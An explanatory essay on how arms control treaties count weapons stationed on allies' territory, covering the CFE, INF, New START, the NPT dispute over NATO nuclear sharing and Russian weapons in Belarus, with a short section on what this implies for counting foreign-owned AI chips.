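# Counting rules for weapons stationed on allies' territory, and what they imply for foreign-owned AI chips

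## Owner, host and controller: what a counting rule has to decide

A counting rule is the provision in an arms control treaty that determines which weapons count, as how many, and toward whose limit. The rule is easy to apply when a state keeps its own weapons on its own soil under its own command, and harder when it keeps them in an allied country. The United States has shared nuclear weapons in various forms with its NATO allies since 1954. It now has nuclear weapons in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey (Hood 2025, *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*). Russia announced in June 2023 that its first nuclear warheads had reached Belarus.

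When a weapon is stationed on an ally's territory, one government owns it and another hosts it. Soldiers from either country may guard it, and either government may be able to order or forbid its use. A treaty that limits how many weapons each state may have must specify whose limit the weapon counts against, which government reports it, and which one admits the inspectors. If the rule is vague, both governments can leave the weapon off their lists.

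### Owner, host, custody and control

The *owner state* is the state a weapon belongs to, and the *host state* is the state where it is located. *Custody* means physically holding and guarding the weapon. *Control* is the power to decide on its use, including the power to order it and the power to veto it. *Stationing* means keeping one state's weapons or forces on another state's territory for a lasting period.

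Suppose that state A owns a missile launcher and keeps it at a base in state B. A's soldiers guard the launcher, and it can fire only if both governments agree. A is the owner and has custody, B is the host, and the two share control because each has a veto. Any one of these facts can change while the others stay the same. If A's soldiers hand the launcher to a crew from B, B gains custody, but A still owns it. If A gives up its veto, B gains sole control of a launcher that still belongs to A. If A sells the launcher to B, it is no longer stationed abroad, even though it has not moved.

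Real arrangements have split these roles too. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) describes the "dual key" arrangements of the 1950s, under which the United States deployed nuclear artillery in Europe for NATO forces to use but kept custody of the warheads. A lease separates ownership from possession. The United States leases Trident II submarine missiles to the United Kingdom, according to *The prohibition on transfer* by the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks state conduct against the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

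Official definitions do not always distinguish the terms. The US Department of Defense (2000) defined custody as responsibility for the control and movement of nuclear weapons and for access to them. "Control" here seems to mean physical charge of the weapon rather than the decision to fire it. The word's meaning is also unsettled in treaty law. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor takes control to mean the power to use a weapon, which B in the example does not have by itself. But Hood points out that the dictionary meaning of control also covers a "restraining" influence, which plainly includes a veto.

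A weapon's presence on foreign soil can also be permanent or temporary. New START, the 2010 US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear arms, distinguishes where a weapon is based from where it is at a given moment. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains "basing" as the use of a permanent facility to support a weapon's long-term operations, as opposed to temporary stationing. A bomber visiting another airfield is "located" there but remains "based" at its home field. The INF Treaty, the 1987 US–Soviet agreement to eliminate ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, called a host a "basing country". The treaty text in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* defines this as a third country where such missiles, their launchers or their support structures were located at any time after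 1 November 1987. Missiles and launchers in transit do not count as "located".

### The parts of a counting rule

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) contains the fullest worked example of a counting rule for stationed forces. The members of NATO and of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, concluded it in 1990 to limit tanks, artillery and other non-nuclear weapons. The US government's commentary on the treaty, available from the Federation of American Scientists as *Article III*, describes counting rules as legally binding recognition that specified items will count in a certain way. According to the commentary, the parties need these rules both to carry out an agreement and to verify it. A complete rule specifies which items count, in what area and against which party's limit, and which party declares them and admits inspectors.

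**The item.** A treaty has to define the items it counts precisely enough that two governments looking at the same object will agree on whether it counts. A CFE battle tank, for instance, is a tracked armoured fighting vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and carries a gun of at least 75 millimetres with a 360-degree traverse. The choice of item can also decide whose weapon it is. West Germany owned Pershing IA missiles whose warheads belonged to the United States, so the weapon is German if the rule counts missiles but at least partly American if it counts warheads. In the last months of the INF talks, according to the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), the Soviet Union insisted that the treaty cover those warheads, while the United States held that it did not apply to third countries' systems.

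The rule must also set how many units each item counts as. START I, the US–Soviet treaty of 1991, assigned each type of missile a set number of warheads, whatever an individual missile carried. New START counts the re-entry vehicles (the casings that bring warheads back through the atmosphere) mounted on each missile. For bombers, the negotiators agreed to count each one as a single warhead, because neither side keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers day to day and an actual count would have produced zero. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* puts a bomber's maximum load at 16 to 20. A treaty total can therefore reflect what a weapon carries, what it could carry, or a figure the parties found convenient.

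A counting rule also has to define its exceptions. The CFE Treaty has seven, among them equipment still in manufacture, equipment used only for research and development, and museum pieces. To keep states from hiding weapons in these categories, the treaty requires that an exemption match a state's normal practice. The Federation of American Scientists commentary gives the example of a state that has long held about 50 tanks for research and suddenly declares 500. The Soviet Union maintained that tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery in its naval infantry, coastal defence, civil defence and strategic rocket forces did not count, and the other 21 signatories disagreed. The dispute held up ratification for several months, until two further legally binding statements settled it. The parties disagreed about whether a weapon's branch of the forces affected whether it counted, not about who owned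 it or where it was.

A counting rule has to define the area it covers, and a limit on a small area is less useful when the items are easy to move. CFE limits apply from the Atlantic to the Urals, with smaller zones inside that area. A weapon in transit through the area does not count if it leaves within seven days. The zones restrict tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery but not aircraft or helicopters, which move too easily for a zonal limit to be practical to verify. Mobility also shaped the INF Treaty. For much of the negotiations, the Soviet Union argued that the treaty should concentrate on missiles in Europe, but the United States insisted on a worldwide rule because the Soviet missiles were easy to transport.

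A treaty can count a weapon against the limit of its owner, its host, whoever controls it, or an alliance as a whole. The CFE Treaty used two of these at once. The version in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993) allowed each alliance 20,000 battle tanks in the whole area and any single state no more than 13,300. An American tank in Germany counted against the American and Western alliance limits, but not against Germany's. The parties signed a revision in 1999 that would have added territorial ceilings, which limit the weapons present in a country regardless of who owns them.

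**The party that declares and admits.** The state whose total includes a weapon is not always the state that can admit inspectors. Under the CFE inspection protocol, the host issues the inspectors' visas because they enter its territory. At a site that holds only a visiting army's equipment, however, the visiting state takes over the rights and duties of the inspected party. That state is also "fully responsible" for its equipment's compliance with the treaty. A bilateral treaty can count a weapon against its owner without the host's signature, but inspections on the host's territory require the host's consent. The INF Treaty's only parties were the United States and the Soviet Union, while many of the American missiles were in Western Europe. The United States therefore signed a separate Basing Country Agreement with Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and West Germany on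 11 December 1987, three days after the treaty itself, in which the five hosts agreed to permit the inspections.

### Limits, stationing bans and transfer bans

Three kinds of provision deal with weapons abroad, and people often confuse them. A numerical limit sets how many weapons a party may have. A stationing ban forbids a party to keep any weapons on foreign territory. A transfer ban forbids a party to hand weapons to another state, wherever the weapons are.

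New START, the 2010 *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* on strategic offensive arms, contained all three. Article II limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads counted on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Article IV barred each side from basing these arms outside its national territory, but submarines could visit foreign ports and bombers could go abroad temporarily if the owner gave notice. Article XIII barred both sides from transferring the arms to third parties, except under patterns of cooperation that already existed when they signed.

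The launcher that A keeps in B shows how the provisions differ. A numerical limit alone would let A leave it there, but it would count toward A's limit. A stationing ban would make A bring it home even if A were far below its limit. A transfer ban would let it stay as long as A handed nothing over, although B's veto could lead to a dispute about whether A had handed over some control. If A gave the launcher to B, A's total would fall by one and A would no longer be stationing anything, but A would have broken the transfer ban. Numerical limits need a transfer ban because a state could otherwise get under its ceiling by giving weapons to an ally that the treaty does not bind.

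The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 matters for stationed weapons because it determines when a weapon has changed hands. In the *Text of the Treaty* published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and Article II forbids other states to receive either. The treaty does not define "transfer" or "control". It has no article on stationing and sets no numerical limits on the arsenals of the five states it recognises as nuclear powers.

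The NATO states hold that a weapon is transferred only when it is in another country and control over it has also passed. Hayashi (2021), in *NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements Revisited in Light of the NPT and the TPNW*, finds that this understanding initially settled whether US weapons in host countries were compatible with the NPT. Many other parties to the NPT object that placing the weapons in the host country is already a transfer. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, interpreting almost identical words in the 2017 ban treaty, counts a change of either possession or ownership as a transfer. If A's soldiers gave the launcher in B to a local crew while A kept its veto, that would be a transfer on the Monitor's reading but arguably not on NATO's.

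Article III of the NPT can cover both host and controller. It requires each state without nuclear weapons to accept international safeguards on nuclear material in all peaceful activities within its territory, under its jurisdiction, or "under its control anywhere". Two states can both have a duty to accept monitoring of the same material without harm, but a numerical limit with the same scope would count some items twice.

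### The treaties and their present status

The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968, and its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. Its Article VII preserves the right of states to set up regional zones free of nuclear weapons. The oldest treaty creating such a zone in an inhabited region is the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which covers Latin America and the Caribbean. Both treaties remain in force.

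The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced an interim agreement in 1972, which expired in 1977, and the SALT II treaty in 1979, which never entered into force. The INF Treaty followed in December 1987. It lapsed on 2 August 2019, six months after the United States gave notice of withdrawal (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2019).

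The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I on 31 July 1991, months before the Soviet Union broke up and left part of its arsenal in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. All three joined Russia in carrying out the treaty, which expired on 5 December 2009. New START entered into force in February 2011. Russia suspended its implementation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, after the United States did not answer a Russian proposal to observe the central limits for one more year.

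The CFE Treaty took effect in November 1992. Russia withdrew in 2023 and the NATO members then suspended their participation, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The 1999 revision never entered into force. Hardly any government still applies the numerical treaties, so they are useful today mainly as models for drafting.

### The same question for AI chips

No treaty counts AI chips. A compute agreement, meaning an international agreement that limits or monitors such chips or their use, would have to make the same choices with one more state involved. A chip may belong to a company from one country (the owner state), sit in a data centre in a second (the host state), and run work for a customer from a third (the *user state*). Another firm may operate the building and have custody of the chip. Control is harder to assign than it is for a missile, because the owner, the operator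 and the host government may each be able to cut the customer off, while the customer decides what the chip computes. The user can also change overnight without the chip moving. The same chips could produce three different sets of national totals, depending on whether a rule counted them against owners, hosts or users.

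## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and US nuclear weapons in NATO countries

The NPT has no numerical limits, so nobody has to decide whether an American bomb at a Belgian air base counts toward an American total or a Belgian one. But the treaty bans transfers of nuclear weapons, and governments have argued since the 1960s over whether, and when, NATO's nuclear sharing arrangements involve a transfer. Under these arrangements, the United States owns and guards the bombs in peacetime, while allied pilots train to drop them in a war.

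### From storage to take-off

The first American atomic weapons for NATO's defence arrived in Europe in September 1954, and by 1960 there were thousands. NATO leaders agreed on formal arrangements for them in Paris in December 1957. According to Alberque (2017), *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*, the host government consented to the deployment, and the United States kept custody and control of the warheads. Nobody could fit a warhead to an allied missile, gun or aircraft and arm it until the US president released it to NATO's supreme commander in Europe, who is always an American. The weapon then came under NATO's control. Alberque was a NATO official when he wrote this history, but he wrote it in a personal capacity.

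The early safeguards were partly mechanical. Under the dual-key arrangement for missiles in Britain, the Royal Air Force could turn on the missile and the US Air Force could arm the warhead, according to Selezneva's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, a history from the Russian think tank PIR Center. A launch therefore required both governments to act.

The bombs now in Europe have an electronic lock, the Permissive Action Link. Nassauer (2000), in *Nuclear Weapons, NATO, and the EU*, describes how an ally would use one of these bombs. American soldiers guard the bombs, and no ally has the codes. Entering a wrong code several times makes the bomb unusable. The ally provides the pilot and a dual-capable aircraft, which can carry either conventional or nuclear bombs. Its air force unit can plan the mission, assign the target and select the explosive yield. If the US president authorises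 use, the American soldiers enter the code and the allied aircraft takes off with the bomb.

According to Nassauer, control passes to the ally at take-off, because the pilot then has the weapon both physically and legally. Alberque says control lies with NATO, under an American commander. Both descriptions can be accurate, since an American general may still be directing the mission after the American lock on the bomb is open. A rule that counted bombs against whoever controls them would have to choose between possession of the weapon and command of the mission. Under Nassauer's definition, a bomb would move from the American total to the ally's at take-off.

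Allies also take part in nuclear planning. Every NATO member except France belongs to the Nuclear Planning Group, where governments discuss targets, whether to ask the United States to use nuclear weapons, and whether to agree if it proposes using them. The US president must still authorize any use of US weapons, whatever the allies advise.

The stockpile is now much smaller than in the Cold War. Burroughs (1999), in *Two Legal Issues Confronting NATO and the Non-Proliferation Regime*, put it at about 150 bombs in Britain and six sharing countries, including Greece. A year later, Nassauer put the number in those six sharing countries at up to 180. More recently, analysts at the Federation of American Scientists have estimated about 100 bombs at six bases in the five current host countries.

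In July 2025 analysts who track military flights concluded that the United States had probably returned nuclear bombs to the air base at Lakenheath in Britain, though neither government has confirmed this. A month earlier, the British government had announced that it would buy 12 F-35A aircraft, which can carry the American bomb, and join NATO's nuclear mission. Britain is a nuclear-weapon state, so Article II does not bind it, but Article I forbids the United States to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone. Giving an American bomb to a British pilot would therefore raise the same problem for the United States as giving one to a Belgian pilot. President Emmanuel Macron said in May 2025 that France was ready to discuss placing its nuclear-armed aircraft in other European countries, with France keeping the decision on their use. If French crews flew the aircraft, France would be stationing weapons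 abroad without the wartime handover that the American arrangement involves.

### What the two articles forbid

In Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons "directly, or indirectly". They also promise not to "assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear state to make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons or control over them. In Article II, the non-nuclear states promise not to accept any transfer, not to make or acquire the weapons, and not to seek or receive help in making them. Neither article mentions training, joint planning or war.

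The United States told its allies in 1967 that the treaty's term "nuclear weapons" meant bombs and warheads. Under that definition, an ally may own the aircraft or missile that delivers an American warhead, as West Germany owned its Pershing IA missiles.

Hood finds two dictionary meanings of "transfer" that lead to opposite results. If it means conveying something from one place to another, flying a bomb from an American depot to a Belgian one is a transfer. If it means handing over possession or control, no transfer has occurred while American soldiers still guard the bomb. Critics can point out that Article I lists "control" separately, which suggests that a weapon can be transferred without it. Hood does not think this settles the matter, because the drafters may have wanted to forbid both handing over a weapon together with control and handing over control alone.

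The Western governments understood "control" narrowly. Britain's delegate told the negotiators in March 1966 that proliferation occurs when a non-nuclear state can fire nuclear weapons without the explicit and concurrent decision of a nuclear state. President Lyndon Johnson had given the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, almost the same definition that January. An ally with a veto, or a seat on a planning committee, has no control in this sense. The Soviet Union wanted to forbid any participation in control. The final text adopts neither position and does not define the word.

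The 1965 drafts of the treaty explained the phrase "directly, or indirectly". The American draft referred to indirect transfer "through a military alliance", and the Soviet draft to transfer "through third States or groups of States". Both described routes by which a weapon might reach a non-nuclear state. The final text names no route, and critics have read the phrase as closing every loophole. The drafts support a narrower reading, in which the phrase bars a state from handing over a weapon through an intermediary but does not make planning or training a transfer.

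Burroughs, a lawyer who opposes nuclear sharing, relies on the second promise in Article I, which bars the United States from assisting non-nuclear-weapon states to acquire control of nuclear weapons. The United States accepts that control could pass to allies in a war, and it already helps them prepare for this in peacetime. If that help counts as assisting them to acquire control, the United States is in breach now, whatever the law may be in wartime. The argument applies more clearly to the United States than to the host countries, because Article II's ban on seeking assistance covers only the manufacture of nuclear weapons.

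### The Multilateral Force and the drafting of the articles

The treaty's wording came out of a dispute over a proposed NATO nuclear fleet that was never built. In December 1960 the United States proposed a Multilateral Force (MLF), which would have put nuclear missiles under NATO command. The first plan was for five submarines with Polaris missiles. In February 1963 President John F. Kennedy replaced the submarines with surface ships crewed by several countries. American officials hoped that the force would give West Germany a say in nuclear strategy and so remove its reason to build a bomb. The US president would still have had to unlock the missiles.

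Soviet leaders saw the fleet as West Germany's first step toward a bomb. Their ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, predicted that the members would replace unanimity with majority voting, which would remove the American veto. Existing NATO arrangements worried Moscow less. In October 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his Warsaw Pact allies that he would not oppose them as long as a treaty restrained West Germany. The Polish leader, Władysław Gomułka, objected strongly and wanted an explicit ban on multilateral nuclear forces.

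The United States and the Soviet Union published rival drafts of the treaty in 1965. The American draft of 17 August banned transfers into the "national control" of a non-nuclear state and any step that would give more states or organisations independent power to use nuclear weapons. It would have allowed a joint fleet with an American veto. The Soviet draft of 24 September banned giving non-nuclear states any right to participate in the ownership, control or use of the weapons. It also banned handing weapons to those states' military personnel, even under an alliance's command, so Belgian or German pilots could not have been given American weapons.

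In October 1965, Spurgeon Keeny of the US National Security Council staff wrote that he would read the Soviet language as a ban on NATO's existing arrangements, but he guessed that Moscow might drop that language if Washington gave up the fleet. Johnson's administration was already moving in that direction. Its officials distinguished a "hardware" solution, meaning shared weapons, from a "software" solution, meaning consultation, planning and training. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara proposed a committee for the software solution in 1965, and it became the Nuclear Planning Group.

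The bargain took shape in New York in the autumn of 1966. On 22 September Secretary of State Dean Rusk proposed to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that their officials draft the two articles together. Gromyko agreed, and said the two governments must agree on what the treaty allowed. The next day the Soviet delegation publicly accused the West of leaving loopholes for West Germany. Rusk protested on 24 September, and Gromyko then conceded that the treaty should state what it prohibited rather than what it allowed, and that it should cover warheads but not delivery systems. NATO's case still depends on this concession. Gromyko did not ask for a ban on consultation, though he reserved the right to raise the issue again. According to Alberque, both men also accepted that the treaty would not deal with control over nuclear weapons during a general war, when "all bets are off".

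A working group of three Americans and three Soviets negotiated until 30 September. The Soviets dropped their language on "participation" in nuclear arrangements, "access" to weapons, training information and "emplacement" in allied territory. In return they got a ban on transfers through a group of states, which ended the MLF. Selezneva describes a later choice between naming military alliances in the text, naming no recipient, and writing "to any recipient whatsoever". Gromyko wanted to name alliances but accepted the last option.

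The dropped Soviet clauses can support either side of the dispute over whether the treaty allows NATO's practice. Moscow asked for wording that would have stopped it and then signed without that wording, which suggests it knew the practice would continue. But an allied pilot is also a "recipient", so the broader final wording arguably covers him even without the special clause on military personnel.

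On 15 October Rusk sent the draft of Article I to Johnson with five assurances. It would:

- leave existing arrangements undisturbed;
- not affect a NATO decision to go to war, or the creation of a nuclear planning committee;
- allow the United States to assign more Polaris missiles or other weapons to NATO;
- leave room for a multilateral body with non-nuclear members, provided that it did not own the warheads;
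- let a future federal European state inherit the nuclear status of one of its members.

The fourth assurance is hard to reconcile with the bargain in New York. Alberque reports that the two sides had agreed to prohibit anything resembling the MLF, but Rusk was telling the president that a multilateral force was still possible if it did not own warheads. Johnson approved the text but reportedly saw "not one chance in a hundred that the Soviets will buy it".

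### Who knew of the American interpretation

In January 1967, William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, answered 12 questions from the West German ambassador, whose government wanted to know exactly what the Soviet Union had accepted. The cable on their meeting, in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), records his principle that the treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit. The Archive's editors add that American officials wanted to avoid flaunting arrangements aimed at Soviet-bloc targets in front of the Soviets.

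American officials reduced the 12 questions to four, discussed the answers with NATO governments, and gave them to the Soviet negotiator Alexei Roshchin on 28 April 1967. The answers cover four subjects:

| Subject | American answer |
|---|---|
| What a state may transfer | The ban covers bombs and warheads. It does not cover delivery vehicles. |
| Consultation and planning | The treaty does not deal with them as long as no weapons or control change hands. |
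| US weapons on allied territory | Deployment involves no transfer until a decision to go to war, when the treaty would no longer be "controlling". |
| European unity | A federal European state could succeed to a member's nuclear status, but a looser multilateral body could not receive weapons. |

Accounts conflict on how the Soviets responded. Alberque writes that they received the paper without comment and never mentioned it in their later statements at the talks. Selezneva, relying on a history by the Soviet negotiator Roland Timerbaev, writes that Moscow firmly refused to be bound by one-sided interpretations and that the Americans assured Moscow it would not be. American documents fit her version better on this point. A briefing paper of 25 March 1967, *Questions Most Likely to be Asked*, told officials that the Soviets understood the US interpretations but would not publicly approve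 NATO's arrangements. A year later, Under Secretary of State Nicholas Katzenbach wrote that Moscow could not be expected to be bound by unilateral interpretations. He added that Washington had warned Moscow of "a very serious problem" if it officially opposed them.

Alberque presents the talks as an effort to remove every ambiguity, but Hood, following the historian Daniel Khalessi, thinks the Americans chose ambiguous words because the Soviets would not accept clear ones. Katzenbach's letter supports Hood's view. In it, he explains that the articles do not explicitly approve NATO's deployments because the Soviet Union would not endorse them.

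Other governments knew less. The Egyptian diplomat Mohamed Shaker wrote that "key delegations" at the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, the treaty's main forum, saw the interpretation, but Hood and her research assistant found no discussion of it in the committee's records. A Swedish diplomat said in 1999 that his country had signed without knowing of the interpretation. The United States published the answers in Senate hearings on 9 July 1968, eight days after the treaty opened for signature, when 56 states had signed. Katzenbach had written that an earlier public discussion would not serve American or allied interests.

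Nassauer argues that even the Soviets could not object properly because they did not know how sharing worked technically. But they probably knew the basic facts. Diplomats discussed the arrangements at the United Nations, and in November 1965 the *New York Times* ran an article headlined "We Are Already Sharing the Bomb". Governments could learn from the newspapers that American warheads were in Europe for allied use, but not that the United States would treat the NPT as inoperative once a war began. Leonard Meeker, the State Department's legal adviser, wanted to make that point clear in Geneva, "lest we later be accused of having negotiated a treaty under false pretenses".

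### NATO's legal argument and its critics

The legal case for nuclear sharing has three premises. The first is that stationing a weapon abroad is not a transfer while the owner keeps custody and control. The second is that the treaty permits whatever it does not prohibit, so allies may train, plan and own suitable aircraft. The third is that the treaty does not govern a general war, so the United States may then hand the weapons to allied pilots. If only the third premise is wrong, the United States may still lawfully keep bombs in Belgium, but it may not lawfully give one to a Belgian pilot.

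Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties set out the usual rules for testing such claims. An interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Later agreements among the parties also count, and so does later practice that establishes their agreement. If the meaning is still ambiguous, the interpreter may turn to the preparatory work. The convention dates from 1969, a year after the NPT opened for signature, but lawyers accept that these rules were already customary law. Hood stresses that preparatory work counts only if it shows a common understanding among all the negotiating states, a condition that weakens much of the diplomatic history as evidence.

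**Stationing.** Dictionary definitions don't settle whether the treaty allows a nuclear state to station its weapons on an ally's territory. Neither does the treaty's purpose of preventing proliferation, because the two sides disagree about whether a bomb under American guard has proliferated. The history somewhat favours NATO. Mexico's delegate observed in July 1966 that neither superpower's draft seemed to forbid a nuclear state to station its own weapons abroad under its own control. The Soviet Union kept a sizeable nuclear force on its allies' territory. India complained in 1967 that the agreed text did nothing about stationing or training, and Mauritius criticised the same gap a year later. Both were thus conceding that the treaty allowed stationing, though they disliked it.

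Others disagreed from the start. Czechoslovakia praised the text in August 1967 for leaving no loopholes. In 1975, the first of the parties' five-yearly Review Conferences declared that all parties had faithfully observed Articles I and II, although both superpowers were openly stationing weapons abroad. Yugoslavia stated for the record that the document did not reflect the debate. Morocco objected to deployments on others' territory in 1980, and Sri Lanka said in 1985 that the act of transfer was itself unlawful. Hood concludes that neither the preparatory work nor later practice shows agreement. Hayashi concludes more firmly that the NPT permits sharing, but Hood replies that this finding relies on secondary accounts of US–Soviet talks and on practice only since 1995.

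Gromyko accepted the principle that the treaty permits what it does not prohibit, which is a common way to draft treaties. But the principle does not help much with the disputed acts. The treaty permits joint planning only if planning gives the allies no control over the weapons, and the parties never agreed on what control is. Burroughs doubts that the United States would accept a claim of only partial control from countries outside NATO. At the 1995 conference, the Philippines asked the Netherlands whether it was a nuclear or a non-nuclear state.

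NATO replies that an ally that can only advise has no power over the weapon. This is convincing for the Nuclear Planning Group, where a single member can neither fire a weapon nor stop the president from firing one. It is less convincing for the training of pilots, who are preparing for when they will have the bomb. Hood notes that many non-NATO states strongly opposed any allied role in nuclear decisions early in the talks, but said nothing about it when they saw the final text. She infers that they thought the ban on transferring control already excluded such a role.

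The US argument about wartime is based on the treaty's preamble, in which the parties cite the need to avert the danger of nuclear war. Adrian Fisher, a senior US arms control official, reasoned that once such a war had begun, the treaty would have failed in its purpose and would no longer bind anyone. When senators asked what kind of war he meant, the administration said he meant a general war, such as an East–West conflict, and not a fight between two minor powers.

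Little in the treaty supports this. No article suspends it in wartime. Article X lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests, so a government that wants to end its duties in a crisis already has a way to do so. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, stated in 2011 that armed conflict does not by itself end or suspend a treaty. At the 1985 Review Conference, the parties also agreed on the strict observance of Articles I and II to prevent proliferation "under any circumstances". Hood reads this as a later agreement that the articles apply in war. She considers this the only part of the sharing dispute that is settled, and settled against NATO.

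NATO could reply that Rusk and Gromyko both accepted a wartime exception. Even if they did, two states cannot create a common understanding for all the others, and the two men may have meant different exceptions. Gromyko's concession concerned a state of general war, but under the answers of April 1967 the treaty stops binding the United States as soon as there is "a decision" to go to war. This matters because NATO has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first. An allied aircraft might have to take off with an American bomb while the fighting was still conventional, and NATO governments would themselves decide that the treaty had lapsed. Burroughs points out that the same reasoning would let any nuclear state arm a friend and any non-nuclear state arm itself.

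The United States could have tried to protect its position with a reservation, a formal statement by which a state excludes or changes part of a treaty for itself. It would have had to communicate the reservation in writing and confirm it on ratification, but it did neither, and Burroughs concludes that the Americans saw their view as an interpretation. He concedes that no state seems to have formally objected before the treaty entered into force. He also concedes that the practice then continued for a quarter of a century before anyone challenged it, in 1995, but Hood's conference records contain challenges from 1980 and 1985. In 1985, for instance, Peru complained about the declared intention to pass control of the weapons to host states in an armed conflict.

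Because Articles I and II are so ambiguous, Hood suggests that opponents of nuclear sharing should rely on Article VI, which obliges all parties to negotiate in good faith toward nuclear disarmament. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that this includes a duty to bring the negotiations to a conclusion. Hood argues that if NATO states had made steady progress since joining the treaty, they would have begun to end nuclear sharing by now. Her argument avoids the dispute over what "transfer" means, but some scholars reject the court's interpretation, and she acknowledges that a state could disarm in other ways first. NATO could also answer that it has made progress, since the number of American weapons in Europe has fallen from thousands to about 100.

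### Russia's reversal and the 2026 Review Conference

Selezneva writes that the Soviet Union thought nuclear sharing violated at least the spirit of the NPT, but kept its criticism quiet while its own weapons were in Eastern Europe. After 1991 Moscow withdrew those weapons to Russian territory and had less reason to hold back. Russia began to demand that the United States bring its bombs home as well.

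Russia made the legal accusation at a preparatory meeting in 2014 and repeated it at the Review Conference on 27 April 2015, when its delegate, Mikhail Ulyanov, said that NATO states violated both articles by training non-nuclear members' servicemen to use nuclear weapons and including them in planning. Alberque calls this a break with a policy that had held since the mid-1960s. He places it in a decade of worsening relations that culminated in American accusations in 2014, including that Moscow had violated the INF Treaty. Russia's complaint concerned training and consultation, the matters on which Gromyko had given way.

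Whether Russia still has the right to object to nuclear sharing depends on what happened in 1967. A state can lose the right to object by staying silent when the situation called for a protest, which lawyers call acquiescence. Alberque's account of Soviet silence would support the conclusion that Russia lost this right, and Selezneva's account of a refusal would undermine it. Hood leaves the question open. Even if Moscow acquiesced, that would not bind the non-aligned states, whose joint statement in 2022 called nuclear sharing a clear violation. China said that year that the parties had never universally recognised the practice. Russia also renewed its own accusation in 2022, and in 2023 it cited NATO's example to justify its weapons in Belarus.

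The parties met again in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. NATO had said in a statement beforehand that sharing was fully consistent with the NPT and predated both the treaty's entry into force in 1970 and its indefinite extension in 1995 (The Brussels Times, *NATO defends nuclear deterrence while blasting Russia and China*, 2026). Other governments therefore had the chance to object, but that does not mean they agreed, and the records of the conferences since 1980 suggest that many did not. Germany, a host state, told the conference that NATO had never stood in the way of nuclear disarmament, according to IALANA (2026), an association of lawyers against nuclear arms. The German branch of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons replied that the government was managing the status quo and had offered no new disarmament initiative.

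The first draft of the outcome document noted a continuing discussion of nuclear sharing, expressed concern about any new sharing arrangement, and recommended more dialogue on Articles I and II, but it did not say whether the existing arrangements were lawful. The concern about new arrangements was topical. Hood reports strong interest within Japan and South Korea in sharing arrangements with the United States.

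The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four versions of the document, but none won consensus (United Nations, *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, 2026). Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that Viet cited difficulties with more than one section but emphasized a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The US delegation insisted on criticism of Iran, and Iran refused it. This dispute was a bigger obstacle than nuclear sharing. The conference was the third Review Conference in a row to fail, after those of 2015 and 2022 (Rauf, *The Bomb Wins Again*, 2026). The parties have therefore still not agreed on whether stationing, training or joint planning breaks Articles I and II. Their 1985 statement that the articles apply "under any circumstances" remains the closest they have come to a joint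 ruling on the wartime handover.

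## Russian nuclear weapons in Belarus since 2023

For decades the legal dispute over nuclear sharing was mostly about NATO. In 2023 Russia announced a similar arrangement with Belarus, its closest military ally, and defended it by citing the American one. Belarus had hosted no nuclear weapons since the last Soviet warheads left in the 1990s.

### From the referendum to the Oreshnik

On 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine partly from Belarusian territory, Belarusians voted for a new constitution that dropped the ban on nuclear weapons in their country, as Hood recounts. In June, Russian President Vladimir Putin promised to supply Belarusian forces with the Iskander, a short-range missile that can carry a nuclear warhead. He also promised to convert Belarusian Su-25 attack aircraft to carry nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Links Nonstrategic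 Nuclear Exercises to Threats*. Russia did not offer any warheads until nine months later.

Putin announced on 25 March 2023 that Russia would place tactical nuclear weapons (shorter-range weapons for use in a regional war) in Belarus. He said the Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, had long asked for them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Weapons in Europe*. Russian instructors began training Belarusian personnel in April. The two defence ministers signed the deployment documents on 25 May, according to The Kyiv Independent's *ISW* (2023). On 16 June Putin said the first warheads had arrived and the rest would follow by the end of the year. Lukashenko said in late December that the deliveries were complete.

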